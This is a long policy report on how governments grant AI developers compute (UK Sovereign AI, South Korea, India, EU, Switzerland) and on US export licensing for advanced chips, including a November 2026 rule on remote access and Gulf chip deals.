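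In June 2026 Sovereign AI doubled the compute available to start-ups, but it did not say how many hours or what share of AIRR they had before or after the change. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values start-up access at about £20 million a year, which must be the total for all companies, since a single maximum award would be worth far less. At an assumed price of £2.50 per GPU-hour, £20 million buys 8 million hours, or 17% of Isambard-AI's theoretical maximum. If the figure predates the doubling, start-ups would now have about 16 million hours, a third of the machine, which is still less than a quarter of what they requested in three months. Halving the assumed price would double the estimates, so they show only the rough scale.

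A larger share for start-ups leaves less for universities until the government adds machines. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers from 43 universities ran 414 projects on AIRR in its early period, when capacity was sufficient. Salmon also reports on an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which found that further allocations, particularly through Sovereign AI, were already beginning to strain the system. The next big AIRR supercomputer is not due until 2030.

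The timing of the offer also surprised some companies. In April the government promised to assess applications on a rolling basis, but Sovereign AI had closed the round by September. A start-up that relied on that promise and spent the summer preparing its application would have missed it.

### National model projects

Other governments have given compute to one or a few teams to build a model for the whole country or region. They differ most in what they ask for when training is finished.

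| Scheme | Compute | What the state asked for | What happens if a team falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU-hours per start-up | Research in the UK; from some firms, a right of first refusal | The public offer sets no penalty |
| South Korea's contest | State-rented GPUs for teams without enough of their own | Models built from scratch, close to the world's best | The ministry drops the team |
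| India's model builders | 4,096 H100s for six months for Sarvam AI, the first chosen | Training in India; strong Indian-language ability | Builders do not face elimination rounds |
| EU Large AI Grand Challenge, 2024 | 8 million GPU-hours shared by four winners | At least 30 billion parameters within a year; open release for non-commercial use, or published findings | Compute ends with the award |
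| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 2026 | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | The equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters; better results than leading systems | Compute ends with the award |
| Switzerland's Apertus | About 6 million GPU-hours for the main run | Full public release; coverage of Swiss languages | The public centre lent extra machines |

#### South Korea

South Korea sets the toughest conditions. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage. It asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models and planned to eliminate teams in reviews about every six months until two remained.

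In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but its model used an image-processing component from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided that this broke the requirement to build independently. The ministry then opened an extra place, which the start-up Motif Technologies won in February.

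The threat of removal gives teams a strong reason to deliver, and the ministry showed it would apply the rule even to one of the country's largest technology companies. But the performance target rises whenever a foreign laboratory releases a better model, so a team can improve and still fall behind. Frequent reviews may also encourage teams to train for the tests. Naver's exit suggests that a developer should get a written definition of "from scratch" before training starts, covering each component and any data that other models generated. Replacing a borrowed component late can mean repeating much of the training.

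#### India

India chose the start-up Sarvam AI as its first national model builder in April 2025. 4,096 H100s running around the clock would supply about 18 million GPU-hours in six months. That is nearly twice the 9.3 million hours approved for ordinary projects, so that total almost certainly excludes the national model builders. Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in early 2026 and let anyone download them.

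A state has good reason to ask developers to support Indian languages, because the market may neglect languages whose speakers have little money to spend. Officials can also easily test the result by having native speakers compare the model with foreign ones. A model of any size that performs no better in Hindi or Tamil than a free foreign one does not justify the compute the state provided.

#### The EU

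The EU asked for modest models in its first competition and gave the four winners, Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Textgain and Tilde, two million GPU-hours each. Tilde, a Latvian company, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in September 2025. In the second competition, which supports one project, the EU asked for a much more ambitious model, one "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems" on a range of tasks (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Applicants had from 13 February to 13 April 2026 to submit proposals.

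The winner would get too little compute for that aim. By the earlier estimate, 2.5% of EuroHPC's GPUs would supply about 6.6 million GPU-hours in a year. Even if every GPU were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak, the winner could perform only about 9 × 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of the 10^27 that David Sacks associates with leading models and slightly less than the EU's regulatory threshold of 10^25.

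A conventional model with 400 billion parameters could train on fewer than 4 trillion tokens with this compute budget, compared with 15 trillion for the much smaller Apertus. EuroHPC JU expects applicants to use a mixture-of-experts design instead, and if only 40 billion parameters were active on each token, the same compute would cover about 39 trillion tokens. This estimate leaves nothing for experiments or failed runs. The winner could build a useful European model, but officials will probably consider it a failure if they judge it by whether it beats the best American systems. An applicant should try to replace that test with one it can pass, such as beating every open model of similar cost in a list of European languages.

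#### Switzerland

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Because public institutions both supplied the compute and built the model, no one needed to bargain over shares. They published the model's parameters, the training code and details of the data in September 2025. It covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German.

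BigScience's model BLOOM, which used subsidised time on France's Jean Zay supercomputer, was an earlier example. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations contributed.

Open release spreads the benefit furthest, since competitors of the team that received the compute can use the result too, but it does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. A government that wants people to use its model therefore has to fund documentation, updates and help for the public bodies that adopt it, as well as training.

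### Terms a developer can negotiate

Small public awards come with standard terms, and asking for changes mostly wastes time. Large awards leave more room for negotiation. The UK fund obtained its right of first refusal from only some of the first recipients, which suggests that terms already vary between companies. Officials can usually drop a term more easily if the developer offers something else that serves the same purpose.

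#### Ownership, publication and confidentiality

A start-up should resist giving up ownership of its model above all other demands, because it will struggle to raise money without it. Officials rarely need ownership. If they want public services to benefit, they can ask for a free or discounted licence to use the model. Sovereign AI's purchasing scheme is a precedent, as suppliers keep their intellectual property and the government encourages them to sell the product elsewhere. To protect the start-up's ownership, the contract should define the results broadly enough to include the model's parameters, code, generated data and training logs.

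A promise to release a model "openly" is too vague for a contract. Some developers publish only the parameters, but the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. A company that has licensed data from a publisher may be unable to share that data. It could instead offer the parameters and a technical report, perhaps six or twelve months after finishing the model, when its commercial lead matters less.

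Complete secrecy is not possible, because the UK lists subsidies in a database and NAIRR publishes abstracts. A company can agree to a public summary in advance and mark its datasets, model parameters and customer names as confidential.

#### Where data and models may go

Where a company trains its models is sometimes part of what it sells. Tarre reports that Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and its customers include defence contractors that cannot send code to foreign-run servers. Such a company needs written answers about who operates the machine, where backups are kept and which outside engineers can log in.

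Officials may also want the finished model to stay in the country, which can hurt a company that serves foreign customers from data centres abroad. A compromise is to keep one complete working copy in the country, which public services have the right to keep using so that the state doesn't lose access, and let the company run other copies wherever it likes.

#### Safety testing

Sovereign AI's public offer includes no safety test before release, although it supports work on "dual-use" systems, which have civilian and military uses. The UK's AI Security Institute could run such a test, and it already uses Isambard-AI for research (Hazell 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). A government has a good case for testing a powerful model that it helped pay for.

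When a government asks to test a model before release, the developer's main concern is delay. The developer should ask for a time limit on testing and a list of the risks that testers will examine. The contract also needs to specify whether the testers can block release or only give advice. If they can block it, the developer will want a way to fix the problem and have the model tested again.

#### Resale

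A ban on reselling free computing hours is reasonable because it stops companies from turning their awards into cash. The ban is harder to apply when customers are involved. Doubleword, for example, runs AI models for other companies and has to test its software on realistic workloads. If a paying customer's requests run on the public machine, the state is subsidising Doubleword's sales, and competitors could complain. The contract could allow a limited trial with named customers and require the company to move to commercial chips once it charges for the service.

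#### Change of control

A foreign firm may buy a company after the state has paid for its training run. This risk matters most in schemes that promise national independence. Cosine's chief executive describes its planned models as "owned and controlled by the UK", but the company has investors from several countries, who will eventually want to sell their shares. The UK government can review and block some takeovers of AI companies under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but only on national security grounds. A sale that poses no security risk could still move jobs and future research abroad.

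Officials could ask for notice of a company's sale, a veto over it, or repayment. A veto makes a company much harder to finance, because investors fear they won't be able to sell. Repayment does less harm if the amount owed falls over time. For example, a company could owe the full value of its compute if a foreign buyer acquired it immediately, with that amount falling evenly to zero over four years. A company awarded £2.5 million of compute would then owe £1.25 million if it were sold to a foreign buyer after two years. That would barely affect the sale of a successful company, but it would give the public some money back.

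#### Milestones and leaving early

Projects fail or change direction, and both sides gain if the developer can return unused compute hours without a penalty. Without that option, a team has a reason to use the hours on unimportant work to make its record look good.

Some milestones create the same problem. According to Startup Mag, a newcomer on UKRI's Innovator route could pass the first-month test by, for example, using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. That was a low hurdle, since about 14 chips running continuously for the month would use that many. It also measured consumption, so a wasteful program would pass more easily than an efficient one. Officials would learn more from a measured training speed, or from a small model that reaches an agreed test score.

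The developer should also secure time to move its files off the system after an award ends. The files needed to resume training a 70-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, and a team normally keeps many saved versions along with its data. A month of storage after the last GPU-hour costs the operator little and prevents a dispute as the award ends.

### Building capability or picking favourites

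Supporters of these deals could point to June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every customer after a US export order banned foreign nationals from using them, as Hazell recounts. British companies that had started building on those models lost access to them overnight. The University of Oxford estimates that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%.

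The episode is a good reason to have a domestic model that no foreign government can withdraw, but a weaker reason for any particular award. The state already controlled Isambard-AI, so awarding time on it doesn't increase the computing capacity that Britain controls, and the machine's chips come from the American company Nvidia. The award can add a usable model and people who know how to build the next one.

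Little evidence so far shows that the UK awards are achieving this. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, reports that Doubleword runs models there at 90 to 95% lower cost than other leading providers, but doesn't explain how the comparison accounts for free chips. Cosine has recruited BT, Lloyds, BAE Systems and others to help shape a coding model due in late 2026. Their interest suggests demand, though a paid contract after delivery would be stronger evidence.

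Two financial estimates both fail to account for what would have happened otherwise. Sovereign AI points to another government programme, in which £100 million of grants accompanied more than £1.25 billion of private investment. Private investors would have backed some of those companies without a grant, so the ratio overstates what the public money achieved. According to Salmon, a government-commissioned report estimates that UK public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1. That estimate covers AI compute investment in general, including university research, so it cannot show whether start-up deals do better or worse than the research they displace.

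Critics can point to the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, who spoke of supporting "strategic national champions" when the fund launched. Strategic relevance is also a loose criterion that leaves officials a lot of discretion. When officials announced the six awards, they were also in talks with about 30 other firms. Besides providing chips, an award signals to investors and customers that the state is behind the company. A rival of equal quality that narrowly misses out then has to compete against a company with both free compute and visible state support.

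The problem is worse because the same fund allocates compute, invests in companies and offers them government contracts. Once it has the right to invest in a start-up, it has a financial reason to give that start-up more compute hours or a contract. None of this proves that worse companies have beaten better ones, and simple favouritism is unlikely because the six recipients work in such different fields. But a conflict of interest remains, and the fund could reduce it by having officials who play no part in its investments allocate the compute.

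A poor choice of recipient does less damage if the recipient has to publish its model, as the Apertus team did, because competitors also gain from the public spending. If the model stays private, as the UK offer allows, the public depends much more on officials choosing well, so the government should at least publish how many hours each company received and why. The April announcement gave only the maximum, and the trade press reported Cosine's 500,000 hours the next day.

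## Obtaining a US export licence for advanced chips

A developer that buys its own chips avoids the conditions on public computing time, but it may need permission from the US government even if it does no business in the United States. US export law covers goods leaving the country and, under the "foreign direct product rule", advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore fall under US law even if it travels to Malaysia without entering the United States.

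The law also applies after the first sale, to re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of owner or use within one country). A company in Bangkok that sells its old H100s to a neighbour may therefore need a licence years after Nvidia sold them.

### Working out whether a shipment needs a licence

The parties check the chip, the destination, the buyer, the use and any exemptions, usually in that order. A shipment that passes one check can still need a licence because of the next.

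Every controlled product has an export control classification number, which the manufacturer can usually supply. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The classification depends largely on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. Under rules from October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's, belongs in the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. Some chips with a lower TPP also belong there because their performance is high relative to their area.

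The next check is the destination. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to countries on the US lists D:1, D:4 and D:5. The D:5 list contains countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a January 2025 rule, names 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are under no embargo. A German or Japanese company buying chips for its own use at home will usually pass this check.

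Exporters need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. This applies even to a single server sold to the London office of a Beijing company. Having a minority Chinese investor does not by itself subject a start-up to this requirement, but under the November rule suppliers are expected to investigate direct and indirect ownership. Such a start-up should therefore have an up-to-date list of shareholders ready.

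The exporter must then consider what the buyer will do with the chips. Older rules cover weapons programmes and military users. Since November 2026, exporting chips to a data centre anywhere in the world can also need a licence if the data centre rents a large amount of compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The test is what the exporter knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Deliberately not asking about a data centre's customers therefore doesn't protect the seller.

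For developers in the five newly listed countries, the most valuable exemption from the licence requirement covers chips going to companies that are based in the United States or have their ultimate parent there. A Malaysian start-up can therefore rent chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider that did not need a licence to import them. This saves the start-up time but makes it dependent on a foreign provider.

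Large operators may have another option. In 2024 BIS began approving foreign data centres in advance, so that suppliers could ship to them without a separate licence for each order. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the data centre's host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure, so a developer needs that government's support to use this route. It should also ask BIS whether the scheme still accepts applicants, because the rules around it have changed twice since it was created.

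### Applying, waiting and accepting conditions

Applicants file online through SNAP-R and can track their applications through STELA. An applicant for a licence to export from the United States must be in the country, but a foreign company can apply for a re-export licence itself. Under the November rule, a data centre's owner or operator can also be responsible for getting a licence if the centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

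Even when the supplier files the application, the developer has to provide most of the information. Officials will want to know who owns the company, where the chips will be, who can use them and for what. Vague answers are risky because officials have little reason to approve a sale if they can't tell who the final users are.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review licence applications alongside BIS under a 1995 executive order, and they normally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case moves up through committees of increasingly senior officials. The regulations require a decision, or referral to the president, within 90 days, but some delays do not count towards that limit, such as time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant or assurances from a foreign government. Three months is therefore a reasonable planning figure,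 but it is risky to sign a data-centre lease that starts as soon as the 90 days end.

The best public guide to licence conditions is the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in January 2026 for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The law firm Pillsbury lists its main conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of those to American customers. The buyer must also have physical security and a way of checking its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

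The laboratory tests and the volume limit apply only to sales to China. A licence for Malaysia or Brazil is more likely to include security and customer checks, because BIS is worried about diversion there. A data-centre operator can prepare by writing a security plan and changing its customer contracts so that it can ask about ownership and share the answers with US officials. Customers may resist these terms, which are easier to agree before they move in.

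### From the first controls to the November rule

The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. The first version of the controls was based partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) removed link speed as a criterion and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

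In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It divided countries into three tiers. A group of 18 close allies faced few limits, while the arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced the strictest. Every country in between received a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie equates to about 50,000 high-end GPUs at 15,800 TPP each. A government could double its country's quota by making certain commitments to Washington. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished parameters of some advanced models.

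The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but did not say with what. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, describes a long period of confusion afterwards, in which companies could not tell whether the parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance still applied.

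NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that, for about a year, the confusion created an opening to supply chips to Chinese companies outside China, and that nobody knows how many they received. In mid-2026 BIS said it would enforce the licence requirement for these companies. However, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

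A Chinese company that could not buy H100s without a licence could still legally rent thousands of them in another country, because BIS did not treat selling computing time over a network as an export. BIS gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### What the November 2026 rule requires

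BIS filed its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS accepts public comments, which close on 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual prior consultation.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, because a presidential order changed the official term. It makes four main changes.

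- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries. Officials say the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly.
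- **Renting to Chinese companies.** Exporters need a licence for chips that will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS will decide case by case. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.
- **Chip factories.** Manufacturers and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show it when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. A Singaporean start-up that designs its own AI chip could therefore find it harder to get the chip made.
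- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally rescinds it, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model parameters.

The licence requirement for the five countries applies to shipments of any size. A Thai university may therefore need a licence to import eight H100s, even though an American cloud company nearby can import 8,000 without one.

#### Deadlines for existing services

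Data centres that were providing significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator who continues without one risks being refused American chips in future.

This timetable is very tight. If officials take as long as the regulations allow, an application filed on the day the rule took effect could take the full 90 days, and one filed in early December could still be pending at the deadline. Operators must obtain a licence by then, not just apply for one. The comment period closes only four weeks before the deadline, so an operator should not count on BIS changing the threshold or extending the deadline in time. It should apply now and prepare a plan to reduce the service if no answer comes.

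Separate relief covers chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster reports that qualifying shipments have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

### Where the 12,000,000 TPP line falls

For data centres with Chinese customers, "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. These would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw just under one megawatt, excluding cooling.

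A cluster of this size is small by the standards of leading developers but still useful. At 40% of peak speed, it could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimates in eight months. A run of 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's figure for leading models, would take it more than a century. Without a licence, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough compute abroad for serious research, but not enough at one data centre to compete with leading developers on scale.

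It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. For the B300, the limit is 222 chips, which a data centre would pass with its 28th eight-chip server. The B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications for an eight-chip server work out at about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second per chip, which gives a TPP of 54,000. The chip's peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits would give a TPP of 36,000 and a limit of 333 chips.

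| Chip | Operations per second, in trillions | Bit length | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B300, on its 16-bit speed | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300, on its highest TPP | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 222 |

An operator who relied on the 16-bit figure could exceed the threshold by 50% without noticing. The method also means that a Chinese customer who stays under the threshold can train faster on H100s than on the newer B300s. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, and at that precision 222 B300s have about a third less peak speed than 760 H100s.

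#### Adding up sites and customers

The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence.

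This definition matters because most large cloud providers connect their sites so that customers can move work between them. Only the compute provided to D:5 and Macau customers counts towards the 12,000,000 threshold, so a huge data centre with one small Chinese customer stays below it. The law firm advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve these customers from the rest, and it expects comments on the threshold and on how compute is added up.

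It is less clear whether compute provided to several small customers should be added together. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies" based in these countries, whereas Wiley refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s, their combined total is 12.6 million TPP. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator would assume that the combined total counts.

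These examples apply the destination, ownership and use checks to typical cases, assuming no other restriction applies.

| Transaction | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A German laboratory buys 1,000 H100s for its own use in Germany | Usually no | Germany is not a listed destination |
| A Malaysian start-up buys 100 H100s for use in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is a listed destination, whatever the quantity |
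| An American cloud company ships 1,000 H100s to its Malaysian data centre for local customers | No | The buyer is American, but the exporter must file reports |
| The same data centre will rent all 1,000 to a Chinese company for training | Yes | The use exceeds 12,000,000 TPP |
| A French data centre will rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company, its only such customer | No | The total is about 7.9 million TPP |
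| The French subsidiary of a Chinese company buys eight H100s | Yes | The ultimate parent is Chinese |

The Malaysian cases show why a company's nationality can matter more than its plans for the chips. The American company is exempt from the requirement for the five countries, but not from the control on renting to Chinese companies.

### The case for the rule

The argument for controlling rented compute is that a chip does the same work whether the user owns it or reaches it over the internet, so a rule that covers only sales leaves most of the benefit available. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It fears that Chinese companies could use large clusters to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, espionage or disinformation.

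Chips have been diverted to China despite the controls, which supports closer checks on destinations. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion with Megaspeed, a company now under scrutiny in Washington, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. However, the overall scale of diversion is uncertain. A high estimate would justify a broad licence requirement, while a low one would favour investigating particular buyers.

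Diversion is also a different problem from legal renting. A licence for Malaysia helps officials see where chips go but does nothing about a Chinese customer who openly rents chips in a country that needs no licence. The data-centre control addresses that customer directly, so its justification depends on whether access to large clusters gives China an important military advantage, not on any estimate of smuggling. BIS lists possible dangers but does not show how much compute each would take, and 12,000,000 TPP is hard to defend as the exact point where those dangers begin.

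### Objections from industry

Chip and cloud companies have different interests. Nvidia loses sales if foreign operators order fewer chips or turn to other suppliers. American cloud providers may gain in the five countries because, unlike their local competitors, they can import chips there without a licence. But they lose large Chinese customers if BIS refuses licences for those customers.

Their lawyers have already identified several points to dispute, the most serious of which concerns past projects. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting was not an export, and operators could reasonably rely on that advice. If BIS now treats some of those projects as violations, companies will be less willing to trust its advice in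 future. Applying the new requirement only from November 2026 would close the gap just as well from then on.

A cloud company could also argue that renting is safer than selling, because it can see who its customers are, watch for suspicious use and end the service. Nvidia can do none of this after selling a chip. This is a good argument for licensing some rentals under strict conditions, which case-by-case review allows, but a weaker one for requiring no licence, because a provider that profits from a customer has little reason to look closely.

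The rule's unusual origin adds to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule's legal force is unaffected, but BIS staff must interpret terms they did not choose, so applicants with questions about linked sites or combined customers may wait longer for an answer.

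### Objections from the affected countries

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts expect the closer scrutiny to slow growth (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

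Malaysian officials want to know how licensing will work and whether local data centres can serve third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls for guidance and support to help companies deal with the stricter requirements.

Johari's strongest complaint is about enforcement. BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. But Malaysia says it lacks proper records of who has bought the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the minister has asked Washington for the importers' names so that the authorities can stop illegal re-exports. It would be unfair to punish a government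 for missing shipments it could not trace. The new licences and monthly reports should give BIS much of this information for future shipments, and sharing it would cost little compared with a trade dispute.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips American companies produce there go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He was talking about chips leaving Malaysian factories, whereas the new licence requirement covers chips arriving at Malaysian data centres. Malaysia can therefore welcome a Chinese data centre while Washington refuses to let that data centre have Nvidia chips.

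Singapore has been more accommodating. Its government said on 16 November that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

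Singapore's offer is useful to Washington because BIS can refuse a licence on its own but needs local help to check what happens to chips after they arrive. The talks could eventually bring easier terms for developers in Singapore. Until they do, a developer there needs the same licence as one in Malaysia, and should apply on the assumption that nothing will change.

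## How chip sales are bargained over between governments and companies

Licensing rules determine who needs Washington's permission to buy advanced chips, but whether Washington grants it can depend on what the buyer, the seller or a foreign government offers in return. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered investment and political support, and its largest AI company can now import chips without a licence, at least until April 2027. Nvidia agreed to give the US government a share of its sales to China and got permission to sell there, but Beijing then let in few of the chips.

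### The Gulf's long wait for chips

In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively stopped shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both had close technology ties with Chinese firms. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that the decision halted or delayed major projects and that Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Gulf governments preferred American technology, but they could now tell Washington that they had other suppliers.

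The Trump administration was more receptive. During the president's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, would lead the work with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). But Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out that the administration had not disclosed, and perhaps had not decided, crucial terms. G42 also still had no chips, because older rules required US approval for every sale and the announcement did not grant it.

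The Commerce Department reportedly authorised chip sales to the UAE only after pressing the country to make good on its investment pledges (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026). Shilov, in *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, reports that the yearly export limit rose from a proposed 100,000 processors to 500,000, and that later licences would depend on how the UAE's investments progressed. Some critics thought Washington had conceded too much without asking for tighter security.

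Microsoft, which had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, got its chips sooner than G42 did. It announced in November 2025 that it had received licences in September to ship the UAE the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or only about 8,000 of the newer GB300s when compared by 16-bit speed. An American company is easier for BIS to approve because BIS can inspect and penalise it at home.

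On 19 November 2025 the department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each could buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Both had wanted far more, with G42 seeking 100,000 chips a year and Humain publicising a figure of 600,000 over three years. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing requires roughly 500,000 chips, so G42's approval covered about 7% of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

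The department did not publish its requirements. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives some idea of them. It says companies in the UAE had to develop systems for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion to meet the terms of earlier approvals. The Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the requirements and set a timetable for delivery, because chips lose value while a buyer waits. By July 2026, fourteen months after the presidential visit, G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size.

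### The UAE rule of July 2026

A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 gave the UAE much of what it had asked for. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the official reasons, including the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States and its own export controls. BIS moved the country into the group containing America's traditional allies, but still required a licence for advanced chips unless the buyer was on a list.

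| Buyer in the UAE | Does it need a licence for advanced chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | No | None |
| UAE government agencies | No | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | None |
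| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | None |

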